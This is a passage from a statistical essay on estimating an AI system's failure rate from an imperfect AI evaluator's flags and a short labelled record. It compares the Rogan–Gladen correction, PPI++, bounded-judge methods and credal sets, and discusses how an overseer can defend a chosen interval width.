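Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. Its denominator is Youden's J.

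In the track record, the evaluator's sensitivity is 0.80 and its false-alarm rate is 1/15, or 0.067, so the estimated failure rate is 0.053/0.733, or 7.3%. At that rate, about 727 outputs were flawed, and the evaluator flagged 582 of them and passed 145. The other 618 flags were false alarms, more than half of the total.

The raw flag rate equals the failure rate only when false alarms and missed flaws are equal in number, which at these rates happens when 25% of outputs are flawed. The flag rate overstates the failure rate below that point and understates it above.

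### Errors multiplied by 1/J

Dividing by J magnifies errors in the flag rate. Here 1/J is 1.36, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate shifts the estimated failure rate by 1.36 points. An error of one point in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by (1 − failure rate)/J, or 1.26 points, in the opposite direction. An error of one point in the sensitivity shifts it by only failure rate/J, or 0.10 points, because few outputs are flawed.

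In Fiedler's biology comparison, the magnification was so large that the corrected intervals for one model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

The 10,000 verdicts contribute little uncertainty. Sampling error in the flag rate is about 0.6 percentage points either way, which becomes 0.9 after dividing by J. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 checked verdicts, and running the evaluator on another 10,000 outputs would not reduce it.

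### How high the failure rate could be

The likelihood-ratio regions for the record run from 0.37 to 0.99 for the sensitivity and from 0.004 to 0.26 for the false-alarm rate. The failure rate is highest when both rates are at their lowest:

(0.12 − 0.004) / (0.37 − 0.004) = 0.32.

At the other extreme, the failure rate could be zero. A false-alarm rate of 0.12 fits the record almost as well as the best-fitting rate (relative likelihood 0.79), and at that rate all 1,200 flags could be false alarms. Rates between 0.12 and 0.26 would produce more than 1,200 flags even from a flawless system, so the tally rules them out.

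These calculations need a parameter region, although next-verdict bounds were enough for a single output. All 10,000 verdicts come from an evaluator with the same unknown rates, so an error in estimating those rates doesn't average out. If the true sensitivity is 0.50, the evaluator misses half the flaws throughout the tally, and the failure rate is 12.3% instead of 7.3%. Next-verdict bounds don't account for this shared error, so they give a range that is far too narrow.

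| Treatment of the two rates | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Observed rates | 7.3% |
| Next-verdict bounds, s = 1 | 0 to 9.5% |
| Next-verdict bounds, s = 2 | 0 to 12% |
| Joint likelihood region, α = 0.147 | 0 to 24% |
| Separate likelihood regions, α = 0.147 | 0 to 32% |
| Separate Clopper–Pearson intervals, 95% each | 0 to 42% |
| Separate Clopper–Pearson intervals, 97.5% each | 0 to 51% |

Two separate 95% regions both contain the true rates only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), because the flawed and sound outputs are independent samples. On a record this short, the likelihood-ratio region for the sensitivity can have coverage as low as 82%, which lowers the joint coverage further. Clopper–Pearson intervals at 97.5% each guarantee joint coverage of at least 95%, but they allow a failure rate of up to 51%. The range for the failure rate will be right somewhat more often than the pair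 of regions, because it can contain the true failure rate even when one of the regions misses its true rate.

The separate regions are also pessimistic because the upper end reaches 32% only if both rates are at the ends of their regions at once. Judging the two rates jointly, as with Youden's J earlier, lowers the upper end to 24%.

Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval from a standard error, after adding one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each class. Their 95% interval for the running record is 0 to 21%. The imaginary verdicts have a large effect on such a short record. They raise the false-alarm rate to 2/17, or 0.118. This is almost the flag rate, so the failure rate calculated from the adjusted figures is only 0.4%.

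Their tests used longer records. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.7, a specificity of 0.9 and 100 labels per class, the interval contained the true failure rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. For most failure rates, an interval based on the raw tally almost never contained the true value. On real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI responses is better, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of random splits but were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

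### Approving a system

Suppose the system must have a failure rate below 10% to be approved. The point estimate of 7.3% meets that standard, but an overseer who requires the whole range to be below 10% can't approve the system with any of the parameter regions in the table. The overseer can't conclude that the system fails the standard either, because the range starts at zero. With next-verdict bounds at s = 1, the overseer would approve the system, because the upper bound is 9.5%.

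With the separate likelihood regions, the upper end falls below 10% only if the evaluator flags no more than about 4% of outputs. If its true false-alarm rate is 6.7%, it will flag more than that even when every output is sound. The overseer would then refuse a flawless system, however many more outputs the evaluator checked. Avoiding this would require a longer track record or a better evaluator.

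*Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats approval as a hypothesis test that uses an imperfect judge and limits the probability of approving a system whose failure rate is too high. As a result, the test sometimes rejects good systems. In the paper's simulations, this happened less often when the judge caught more flaws or raised fewer false alarms. The test with the judge did better than a test on the human labels alone only when the judge was good enough. It always did better if the judge's error rates were known exactly, so most of the difficulty is in measuring those rates.

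### Where to spend the next hour of labelling

The standard error shows which labels would make the estimate more precise. Let F be the failure rate and N the number of verdicts in the tally. In the terms used here, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is the sum of three parts, divided by J²:

- flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / N
- F² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of flawed outputs checked
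- (1 − F)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of sound outputs checked

For the running record, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points. The sound outputs account for 95% of the variance, the flawed ones for between 4 and 5%, and the tally for the rest. By this measure, the overseer should label more sound outputs, even though the record already has three times as many sound outputs as flawed ones.

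Lee and colleagues turn this into the rule that divides up the labelling budget after their pilot. The ratio of flawed to sound outputs should be roughly

[flag rate / (1 − flag rate)] × √(miss rate / false-alarm rate).

With the adjusted rates from the running record, this is 0.21, so a budget of 100 labels would cover about 18 flawed outputs and 82 sound ones. In the paper's simulations, the rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

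The advice changes if the overseer mainly wants to lower the upper end of the range. Suppose the overseer can add 15 labels in the next hour, all from one class, and the evaluator does as well on them as before.

| Record | Standard error | Upper end with separate likelihood regions |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 8.3 points | 32% |
| 15 more sound outputs | 6.0 points | 30% |
| 15 more flawed outputs | 8.2 points | 20% |

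The standard error describes small changes around the best estimate, where few outputs are flawed and the sensitivity hardly matters. At the upper end, the system produces many flawed outputs and the evaluator misses most of them. Only checks on flawed outputs can make that case less plausible. An approval rule depends on the upper end, so those 15 labels should go to flawed outputs. The overseer will eventually need labels on unflawed outputs too, because even if the sensitivity were known to be exactly 0.80, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate would leave the upper end at about 15%.

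The outputs the evaluator flagged don't include the flawed ones it missed, so the overseer would have to plant the flawed outputs or collect failures that users reported. At a failure rate of 7.3%, finding 15 flawed outputs by random labelling would take about 200 labels, and with that many the overseer might not need the correction.

### Counting flaws directly

An overseer who can label a random sample of the system's outputs can count the flaws directly. Lee and colleagues ask when the corrected tally is more precise than this count, given the same number of human labels and an unlimited number of AI verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected tally is never more precise when J is below about 0.71. If both are 0.90, it is more precise only for failure rates between 17% and 83%. With the rates observed in the running record, that range is 18% to 64%, so at a failure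 rate of 7.3% the overseer would get a more precise estimate by counting.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference combines the count with the tally. It starts from the share of flawed outputs in the random sample and adjusts it for any difference between the evaluator's flag rates on the full stream and on the sample. A version called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

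estimate = share flawed in sample + λ × (flag rate on stream − flag rate on sample).

If the sample contains a larger share of flagged outputs than the stream, it probably also contains too large a share of flawed ones, and the adjustment corrects for this. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from the human count alone. Fiedler gives this as the reason PPI++ handles poor judges better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. On the biology questions, PPI++ gave the most accurate estimates overall of each model's accuracy, though most of its intervals for the difference between the models missed the true value.

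To bring the estimate's one-sided 95% upper limit below 10%, the overseer would need about 500 labels with the Rogan–Gladen correction, 245 with a direct count and 160 with PPI++. These figures assume that the observed rates are right and the estimate stays at 7.3%.

The saving depends on the record being a random sample from the same stream. It probably isn't, because a quarter of the outputs in the running record are flawed, compared with an estimated 7.3% of the stream. PPI++ would start from 25% and adjust it only partway, to about 15%. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this error because it does not use the share of flawed outputs in the record. Lee and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation where the failure rate was 50% on the stream and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Of the estimates they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

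The correction therefore suits an overseer whose labelled outputs come from planted flaws or from an earlier period with a different failure rate. It still requires the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the tallied outputs as on the labelled ones, and they may not be if the evaluated system has changed.

### Accepting some bias for less variance

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. It chooses the values that make the human labels and the AI verdicts most probable, restricting each error rate to a 75% credible interval. It gets each interval by updating a uniform prior with the human labels. For the running record, the intervals would be 0.52 to 0.89 for the sensitivity and 0.04 to 0.21 for the false-alarm rate.

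The restriction keeps a few unusual labels from pushing the estimate to an implausible value. It also introduces some bias, because a 75% interval excludes the true rate about one time in four. The intervals are meant to steady a single estimate, and an overseer shouldn't use them as bounds for an approval decision, because the two intervals together contain both true rates only about 56% of the time.

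Shen and colleagues tested the method on two main tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times with different labelled samples. They used Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, to estimate how often a small AI classifier was wrong, with a larger model as the judge. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of AI responses with human safety labels, to estimate the share of one model's responses that were unsafe. The restricted method had up to roughly 9% lower mean squared error than existing methods, including PPI++. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction has the same effect as adding about 10% more labels.

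A second version divides the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates separately in each. When labels were scarce, it reduced the squared error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and by slightly more than 30% on SafeRLHF. Collecting about 43% more labels would give the same 30% reduction. The largest gains came when the researchers assigned more of the human labels to the groups where the judge was less certain. The advantage on Jigsaw was smaller when labels were spread evenly across the groups.

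Shen and colleagues analysed the extreme case of a restriction, in which the overseer fixes each error rate at a single value. If a value is wrong, the variance of the estimate still shrinks as data accumulate, but the bias remains. Suppose the true rates are those observed in the running record, but the overseer fixes the false-alarm rate two points too low, at 4.7%. With a long tally, the estimated failure rate settles near 9.7% instead of 7.3%. By their formulas, fixing the rate at this wrong value would still reduce the squared error if the overseer had fewer than about 70 human labels, because the estimate would otherwise vary so much, but with more labels the bias would add more error than the lower variance removes.

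An error in the false-alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 7.3%, it causes about 13 times as much bias as an equal error in sensitivity. Intervals from the current labels are less dangerous than fixed values because they narrow around the true rates as the record grows. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't cover these intervals, so the evidence for them is experimental.

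The method did badly in simulations with very low failure rates. When the true failure rate was 1%, the judge was right 99% of the time on both classes, and there were 25 human labels, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 12 percentage points. Counting the flaws in the 25 labelled outputs would have given a typical error of 2 points. The average estimate was only 2%, so a few runs must have gone badly wrong. One weakness is that 78% of such samples contain no flawed output. The 75% interval for the sensitivity then depends entirely on the prior and runs from 0.125 to 0.875, which excludes the true value of 0.99. An overseer whose sample contains no flawed outputs should therefore avoid this restriction and report an upper bound from the direct count. When all 25 outputs are sound, that bound is about 11% at the one-sided 95% level.

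## How a chosen width can be defended

The overseer in the running example accepts passed outputs at s = 1 but escalates them at s = 2. A developer who dislikes the escalation will ask why s should be 2, and the overseer can't answer that from the record. The same question applies to the choice of α, ε or an expert's range.

An overseer could give four kinds of answer:

- Sets built this way contain the truth at a known rate over many evaluators.
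- The set contains every prior that a reasonable critic would propose.
- The decision is the same at every width that anyone could defend.
- Someone fixed the width before seeing the verdicts.

### Coverage over many evaluators

An overseer can back-test a claim about coverage on judges whose accuracy is already known. This requires a large dataset in which every verdict of an AI judge has a trusted label.

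1. Calculate the judge's accuracy on the whole dataset and treat it as the truth.
2. Draw 20 verdicts at random and build each set from those alone.
3. Note whether the full-sample accuracy falls inside each set, and how wide the set is.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, then do the same for other judges and tasks.

With 1,000 draws, the measured coverage of a 95% interval will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of its true coverage. The dataset should be much larger than the sample. If it has only 100 items, the 20 drawn are a fifth of the items that define the true reliability, so their sampling error is about 10% smaller than in a real application.

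For purely random draws, the binomial distribution gives the results in advance:

| Set built from 20 verdicts | True accuracy 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, 95% (also the Dirichlet region at s = 1) | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Wilson, 95% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio, α = 0.147 | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Next-verdict bounds, s = 2 | 47% | 56% | 74% |
| Next-verdict bounds, uniform prior with ε = 0.1 | 23% | 27% | 36% |

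Coverage can therefore support a choice of α or of a confidence level, but not a choice of s or ε when they produce next-verdict bounds, because those bounds aren't meant to contain the true accuracy. To test those bounds, the overseer instead draws 20 verdicts from each of many judges, keeps the judges that got 18 right, and counts how often their next verdict is right. If half the judges have an accuracy of 0.90 and half 0.70, the next verdict is right 88% of the time, which is inside the bounds of 0.82 and 0.91. If all of them have an accuracy of 0.75, it is right 75% of the time and the bounds fail.

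Redrawing from one dataset can't test an expert's range. The range doesn't change between draws, so for a given judge it is either always right or always wrong. To test the expert, the overseer needs their ranges for many judges, as in Cooke's method. Random draws also can't test an ε meant to cover unfamiliar future cases, because a random sample has no systematic gaps. The overseer could test that ε by drawing the 20 verdicts only from the oldest or easiest cases and comparing the judge's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the whole dataset.

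Critics will attack the premise that the new evaluator resembles those in the back-test. A subtler problem is that an interval can have the stated coverage over all evaluators but lower coverage over the ones the overseer accepts. Suppose the overseer requires a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of at least 0.80, which takes 20 correct answers out of 20. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.79 passes 0.9% of the time, and one with an accuracy of 0.90 passes 12% of the time. If 90 of 100 candidates are the weaker evaluators and 10 are the better ones, about 0.8 weaker and 1.2 better evaluators will pass on average. About four in ten accepted evaluators then fall short of the standard, even though the interval covers the true accuracy at least 95% of the time for every candidate.

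### Published coverage studies

Most published tests of interval methods use the accuracy of AI models on short benchmarks. The results also apply to evaluators, because verdicts, like benchmark answers, can be scored as right or wrong. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Intervals based on the central limit theorem, such as the Wald interval, contained the true accuracy less often than their stated level. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed answers, also did so too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to their stated levels even on the smallest samples.

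The Bayesian result is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Real evaluators are mostly better than a coin flip, so their accuracies don't follow that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues also drew the true accuracies from other distributions and got a much weaker result, that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the ones based on the central limit theorem.

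Arawjo comes closer to the back-test described above, because he drew small subsets from large sets of real benchmark results as well as simulating data. For right-or-wrong scores on samples of 15 to 100, he recommends the Wilson interval and advises strongly against the bootstrap. He reports each method's worst and average coverage, which seems wise given how much the figures in the table above vary with the true accuracy.

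A method should be judged on the width of its intervals as well as their coverage, because an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes a real method whose intervals were nearly that wide. The researchers split the human votes on each pair of chatbots 1,000 times, keeping 10% (41 to 49 votes) as labels and hiding the rest, and built 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate. Intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction contained the true win rate every time, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide. PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and had close to the stated coverage. Intervals from the raw AI verdicts covered the true win rate almost always or never, depending on the judge and the pair.

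A back-test must also copy the way the overseer collected and used the labels. *CELEUS* (2026) tests a method that keeps collecting data until its interval is 0.05 wide. At that stopping point, the intervals missed the true value less than 5% of the time on every dataset, but the paper notes that this doesn't establish coverage at every earlier look. Fiedler simulated an overseer who measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another's. When the judge's Youden's J differed by only 0.05 between the two models, coverage fell below the stated level, even for judges of moderate quality. A back-test that used labels from the right model would not have revealed this shortfall.

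### Priors that critics would propose

The standard argument for s = 2 is that the set then includes the priors statisticians have proposed to express ignorance. This defence assumes that the list of critics is complete and that anyone left off it is unreasonable.

Suppose a critic has seen several poor evaluators, expects this one to be right 40% of the time, and gives that expectation the weight of 10 verdicts. After 18 correct verdicts out of 20, the critic would put the chance that the next verdict is right at 22/30, or 0.73. This is well below the lower bound of 0.82 at s = 2, but within the bounds of 0.60 and 0.93 at s = 10. The choice of s can then be argued in terms of whether this critic is reasonable, which is easier to debate because the critic can point to the poor evaluators.

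The set can include a critic's answer to one question but exclude the same critic's answer to a different question. Another critic expects 80% accuracy, with as much confidence as 40 verdicts would give. That prior gives the next verdict a 0.83 chance of being right, which is inside the bounds at s = 2. But it gives a probability of only 0.07 that the accuracy is at least 0.9, while the set gives 0.15 to 0.64. An overseer who uses this defence should therefore ask critics for their priors in advance and check whether the set includes each critic's answer to the question that matters for the decision.

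Even a complete list wouldn't show that the set contains the evaluator's true reliability, since the critics could all be wrong. The defence shows only that the overseer hasn't favoured some critics over others.

### Decisions that don't depend on the width

The argument about s is pointless if every value leads to the same decision. When a missed flaw is 20 times as bad as a check, the running example's decision flips at an s of about 1.65, so the choice between 1 and 2 matters. If a missed flaw is only 15 times as bad, the threshold for accepting a pass rises to 1/15, or 0.067. At s = 3, the most pessimistic member gives the next flawed output a 4/8 chance of passing and the next sound one a 14/18 chance. With one output in ten flawed, the probability that a passed output is flawed is then

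0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.778) = 0.067.

The flip point is therefore exactly 3, and people who disagree about whether s should be 1 or 2 can both accept the pass.

This is the most convincing of the four defences when it works, because the overseer doesn't have to persuade anyone that a particular width is right. It does require agreement on how bad a missed flaw is compared with a check, on the base rate, and on the largest width worth considering, and a critic can dispute any of these instead. The defence also applies to only one decision at a time. Another overseer who uses the same record, but considers a missed flaw 20 times as bad as a check, has to start again.

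### Fixing the width in advance

Suppose the policy is to rely on the evaluator if the lower next-verdict bound is at least 0.80. The evaluator must then get at least 18 of 20 verdicts right at s = 2, but only 17 at s = 1. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.75 gets at least 18 right 9% of the time and at least 17 right 23% of the time. A developer who wants the evaluator to pass, and who can choose between the two values after seeing the score, will choose s = 1 if the score is 17.

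A developer who had to choose s in advance would still choose 1, because a smaller s never lowers the bound. Fixing s early therefore makes a difference only if it is chosen by someone with no interest in a higher bound. Advance commitment is more useful for choices where the developer can't know which option is favourable until the results are in, such as which outputs to count. If the developer can dismiss one disappointing sample of 20 as a pilot and draw another, the 9% chance at s = 2 rises to 17%.

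The defence assumes that the plan's date is genuine, that nobody had already seen part of the record, and that the plan covers every choice that could matter. Even then, it shows only that nobody fitted the width to the verdicts. A width written down in advance can still be unreasonable.

### Are the bounds as arbitrary as a single number?

Critics of credal sets often say that these sets replace one arbitrary number with two. For the running record, the complaint is partly justified. Moving from s = 1 to s = 2 reduces the next-verdict lower bound by 0.039, while moving from Haldane's prior to the uniform prior reduces the single-prior estimate by 0.036. The choice of s therefore affects an overseer who acts on the lower bound about as much as the choice of prior affects an overseer who uses a single prior.

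The sets are nested, so everyone can agree that a wider set is more cautious. Single priors have no such order, because a prior that is pessimistic for one claim can be optimistic for another. A reader who finds s = 1 too bold can see what s = 2 or s = 5 would give. The overseer can publish the bounds as a function of s and leave the choice to whoever makes the decision.

That reply works for reporting but not for deciding, because someone eventually has to accept or escalate. The cut-off on s is then as arbitrary as any other, so the overseer still needs one of the four defences.

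### One hierarchical prior instead of a set

A Bayesian critic can propose using a single distribution instead of a set. In a hierarchical model, each evaluator's accuracy is drawn from a population with an unknown mean and spread. The overseer puts a prior on that mean and spread and updates it with the records of earlier evaluators. The overseer no longer picks s by hand, because the population's spread determines how many imaginary verdicts the prior on an evaluator's accuracy is worth.

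Suppose ten earlier evaluators eventually had long records, and their accuracies had a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The beta distribution with that mean and spread has a strength of

0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² − 1 = 50 imaginary verdicts.

That is 42.5 right and 7.5 wrong. Adding the running record gives a probability of 60.5/70, or 0.86, that the next verdict is right.

Ten evaluators give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.034 to 0.091, so the strength could be anywhere from about 14 to 107. But this hardly affects the probability for the next verdict, which ranges only from 0.86 to 0.88 if the mean is kept at 0.85. The Dirichlet model at s = 2 gives a wider range, from 0.82 to 0.91. An overseer who has ten comparable evaluators with long records should probably prefer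 the hierarchical model, because it uses relevant evidence that the Dirichlet model leaves out.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that when benchmark questions came in related groups, a hierarchical model was the only method they tested that had the right coverage at every sample size. Here too, the simulated data came from the model the method assumed.

The case is much weaker for the first evaluator of its kind. With no earlier records, the answer depends on the prior for the population's mean and spread, and a critic can dispute that prior just as easily as s. Trying several priors and reporting the range of answers is sensible, but it produces a credal set again. The model also assumes that the new evaluator belongs to the same population as the old ones, and a developer who has just switched to a different kind of model has to justify this assumption.

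### Escalating everything

A wide enough set makes the evaluator useless. In the running example, every output the evaluator passes has the same range of probabilities, so at s = 2 a cautious overseer escalates all of them.

However, the escalated cases become new checked verdicts, so the width determines how long full checking lasts. If 2.3% of passed outputs are flawed, as the observed rates imply, the upper probability falls below 0.05 after about 70 checks at s = 2 and about 355 at s = 10. An overseer who proposes s = 10 is in effect asking for about 285 more checks, and others can ask whether the extra caution justifies them. If the width comes from doubt about unfamiliar cases, escalating only those cases requires far fewer checks than escalating everything.

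Narrowing the set to avoid escalation can exclude the true reliability. Löhr and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that came up heads six times in ten tosses. At α = 0.9, the likelihood-ratio region runs from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true value of 0.5. They call one method better than another only if it is at least as good in coverage and narrowness, and strictly better in one of them. By that standard, most changes in α make a method neither better nor worse, so a choice of α can be justified only by weighing the harm from missed flaws against the effort of checking.

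### When learning something widens the set

More information can widen a credal set rather than narrow it, whatever the information turns out to be. Philosophers call this dilation.

Suppose a long record has established that evaluator A is right on 90% of outputs. The overseer asks a second judge, B, for a verdict on the same output, and B disagrees with A. Let u be the probability that B disagrees when A is right, and v the probability that B disagrees when A is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is right is now

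0.9u / (0.9u + 0.1v).

If nobody has ever checked B, u and v could each be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the result. If B had agreed, the formula would have 1 − u and 1 − v in place of u and v, and the range would still be 0 to 1. The overseer therefore knows that asking B will replace an exact 0.90 with the full range from 0 to 1, whichever answer B gives.

| B's accuracy, both when A is right and when A is wrong | A is right, before asking B | After B disagrees | After B agrees |
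|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.99 |

Critics see this widening as a sign of a flaw in credal sets. The overseer who would give something up to avoid hearing which evaluator a coin had picked was in a similar position. Defenders answer that the members of the set always differed on what B's verdict would imply. They all gave 0.90 only as an average over B's two possible verdicts, and learning the verdict reveals the difference. A single prior avoids the widening, but only by assuming values for u and v that nobody has measured.

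The defenders' explanation seems right, but it leaves open what the overseer should do with the wide range. Following A regardless of B's verdict gives the right answer 90% of the time under every member of the set. An overseer who instead updates on B and then guards against the worst case loses that guarantee. It makes sense to leave an unchecked judge out of the decision until there is some evidence about it, and the last row of the table shows that a little is enough. If B is right at least half the time in both kinds of case, its agreement can't count against A and its disagreement can't count in A's favour.

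### Elga's case for sharp probabilities

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, goes further and argues that a rational person cannot have a credal set at all. The argument uses two bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person knows in advance that both bets will be offered, one right after the other, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H in between. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person will take at least one of the bets, because taking both guarantees a gain of $5 and refusing both gains nothing.

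If the person has a precise probability for H, at least one of the bets is always favourable, because Bet A is favourable when that probability is below 60% and Bet B when it is above 40%. But if the probability of H is only known to be between 10% and 80%, each bet is favourable under some members of the set and unfavourable under others. Many rules for credal sets then allow the person to refuse A and then refuse B.

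The same problem arises with the running record. At s = 2, the probability that the evaluator's accuracy is at least 0.8 lies between 0.63 and 0.94. Suppose one contract loses 1 if the accuracy is at least 0.8 and wins 5 if it is not, while another wins 2 if it is and loses 4 if it is not. Together they gain 1 either way. But the worst expected result is −0.64 for the first contract and −0.22 for the second, so an overseer who applies gamma-maximin to each contract separately rejects both and misses the certain gain.

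Elga considers several solutions. Always betting on the midpoint of the range works, but it sets an exact price for every bet, and the evidence was supposed to be too thin for that. A person could instead narrow the range after refusing Bet A, but they would be changing their opinion about the weather without learning anything about it. They could also plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to keep to this plan, since Bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered Bet A first.

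Isaac Levi, one of the main advocates of credal sets, accepts the conclusion and holds that a rational person may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with credal sets can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also concludes in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established his case.

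In Elga's example, someone who follows gamma-maximin and looks ahead will take both bets. After taking Bet A, they can take Bet B and be sure of $5, or refuse it and face a worst expected result of −$5, so the rule requires taking it. After refusing Bet A, the rule requires refusing Bet B too, which leaves them with nothing. A footnote in Elga's original paper listed a rule of this type among those that can permit refusing both bets, but *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) includes that footnote among the paper's errors. The lesson for an overseer is to judge related decisions together. Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem as easily for more permissive rules, because they still allow either choice on Bet B after Bet A is refused.

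Elga's objection to planning is also weaker for an institution than for a gambler. It applies only if the planner loses nothing by breaking the plan, and a regulator that departs from its published policy usually loses trust.

James Joyce, whom Elga quotes as an opponent, gives the main reason for credal sets, which is that a spread of values can reflect incomplete evidence in a way that no single value can. Twenty verdicts do seem to be incomplete evidence. Elga's argument for precise probabilities also wouldn't identify the right number. Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence might hold different precise probabilities, and that a person who isn't perfectly rational might use a rule for imprecise ones. An overseer who accepts Elga's argument can therefore still publish a set as a summary of the precise opinions that the record permits, but can't treat it as an ideal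 reasoner's state of mind.

### Who gains from a narrow set

A developer who wants approval benefits from a narrow set, while a reviewer who will be blamed for a missed flaw but not for needless checks benefits from a wide one. Each can argue credibly for the width that suits them.

The developer can raise the reported lower bound even more by choosing what to report than by choosing s. For the running record, changing s from 2 to 1 raises the lower next-verdict bound by about 0.04, whereas reporting next-verdict bounds at s = 2 instead of the Clopper–Pearson interval raises the lower end by about 0.14. A reviewer who questions only s may therefore miss the larger increase.

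The reviewer's errors are harder to see than the developer's. When a developer's narrow set lets a bad evaluator through, someone may eventually notice the flaws the evaluator missed, but the only evidence that a reviewer's wide set has kept a good evaluator out of use is a long list of checks that found nothing.

One remedy is to score both parties on intervals for evaluators whose accuracy later becomes known. Arawjo uses a measure of this kind, the interval score, to compare statistical methods. For a 95% interval, the score is

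width + 40 × (distance by which the truth falls outside the interval),

and lower is better. Suppose a developer presents the next-verdict bounds, 0.82 to 0.91, as an interval for the true accuracy. The score is 0.09 if the accuracy turns out to be 0.85 but 2.8 if it turns out to be 0.75. The Clopper–Pearson interval scores 0.30 in both cases, and a reviewer who always says "0 to 1" scores 1. Over many evaluators, people get the best average score by reporting the interval they actually believe. The method needs long records to score against, so it can discipline people who assess many evaluators but not someone who assesses one.

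If no such records exist, a third party can set the width and let the developer narrow the interval by paying for more labels. A developer who wants a narrower interval then has a reason to produce evidence instead of arguments, provided that someone else chooses which outputs to label.

### What a written justification should contain

A third party should be able to recalculate the result and see which choices it depends on. For the decision to escalate passed outputs in the running example, the document could look like this:

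| Item | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 4 of 5 flawed outputs flagged, 14 of 15 sound outputs passed | Recount from the stored outputs, labels and verdicts |
| Origin | How the outputs were chosen, who labelled them, which model versions and prompt produced the verdicts | Relabel a few outputs and rerun the evaluator |
| Quantity | Bounds on the probability that the next passed output is flawed, not a region for the long-run rate | Compare it with the decision rule |
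| Setting | s = 2 for each class, because the set then takes in the uniform prior | Propose a reasonable prior that gives an answer outside the bounds |
| Costs and base rate | A missed flaw counts as 20 checks, and 10% of outputs are flawed | Compare with past incidents and a labelled sample of the stream |
| Result | 0.017 to 0.055, against a threshold of 0.05 | Recalculate |
| Flip point | The decision changes at an s of about 1.65 | Recalculate with other costs and base rates |
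| Timing | Who fixed each setting, and when | Compare with the date of the first label |

If the justification relies on coverage, it should also include the code and data for the back-test, the average width, and the coverage for each judge, since average coverage can hide a judge for which the method fails. The justification should state any known faults in the record, such as groups of related outputs or cases that nobody could label, and give the bounds after allowing for them.

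People sometimes have good reasons to change a setting after the labels arrive, such as discovering that five of the outputs were variants of the same bug. They should then report the results under both the old and new settings, so that readers know to examine the reason closely if the change reversed the decision.
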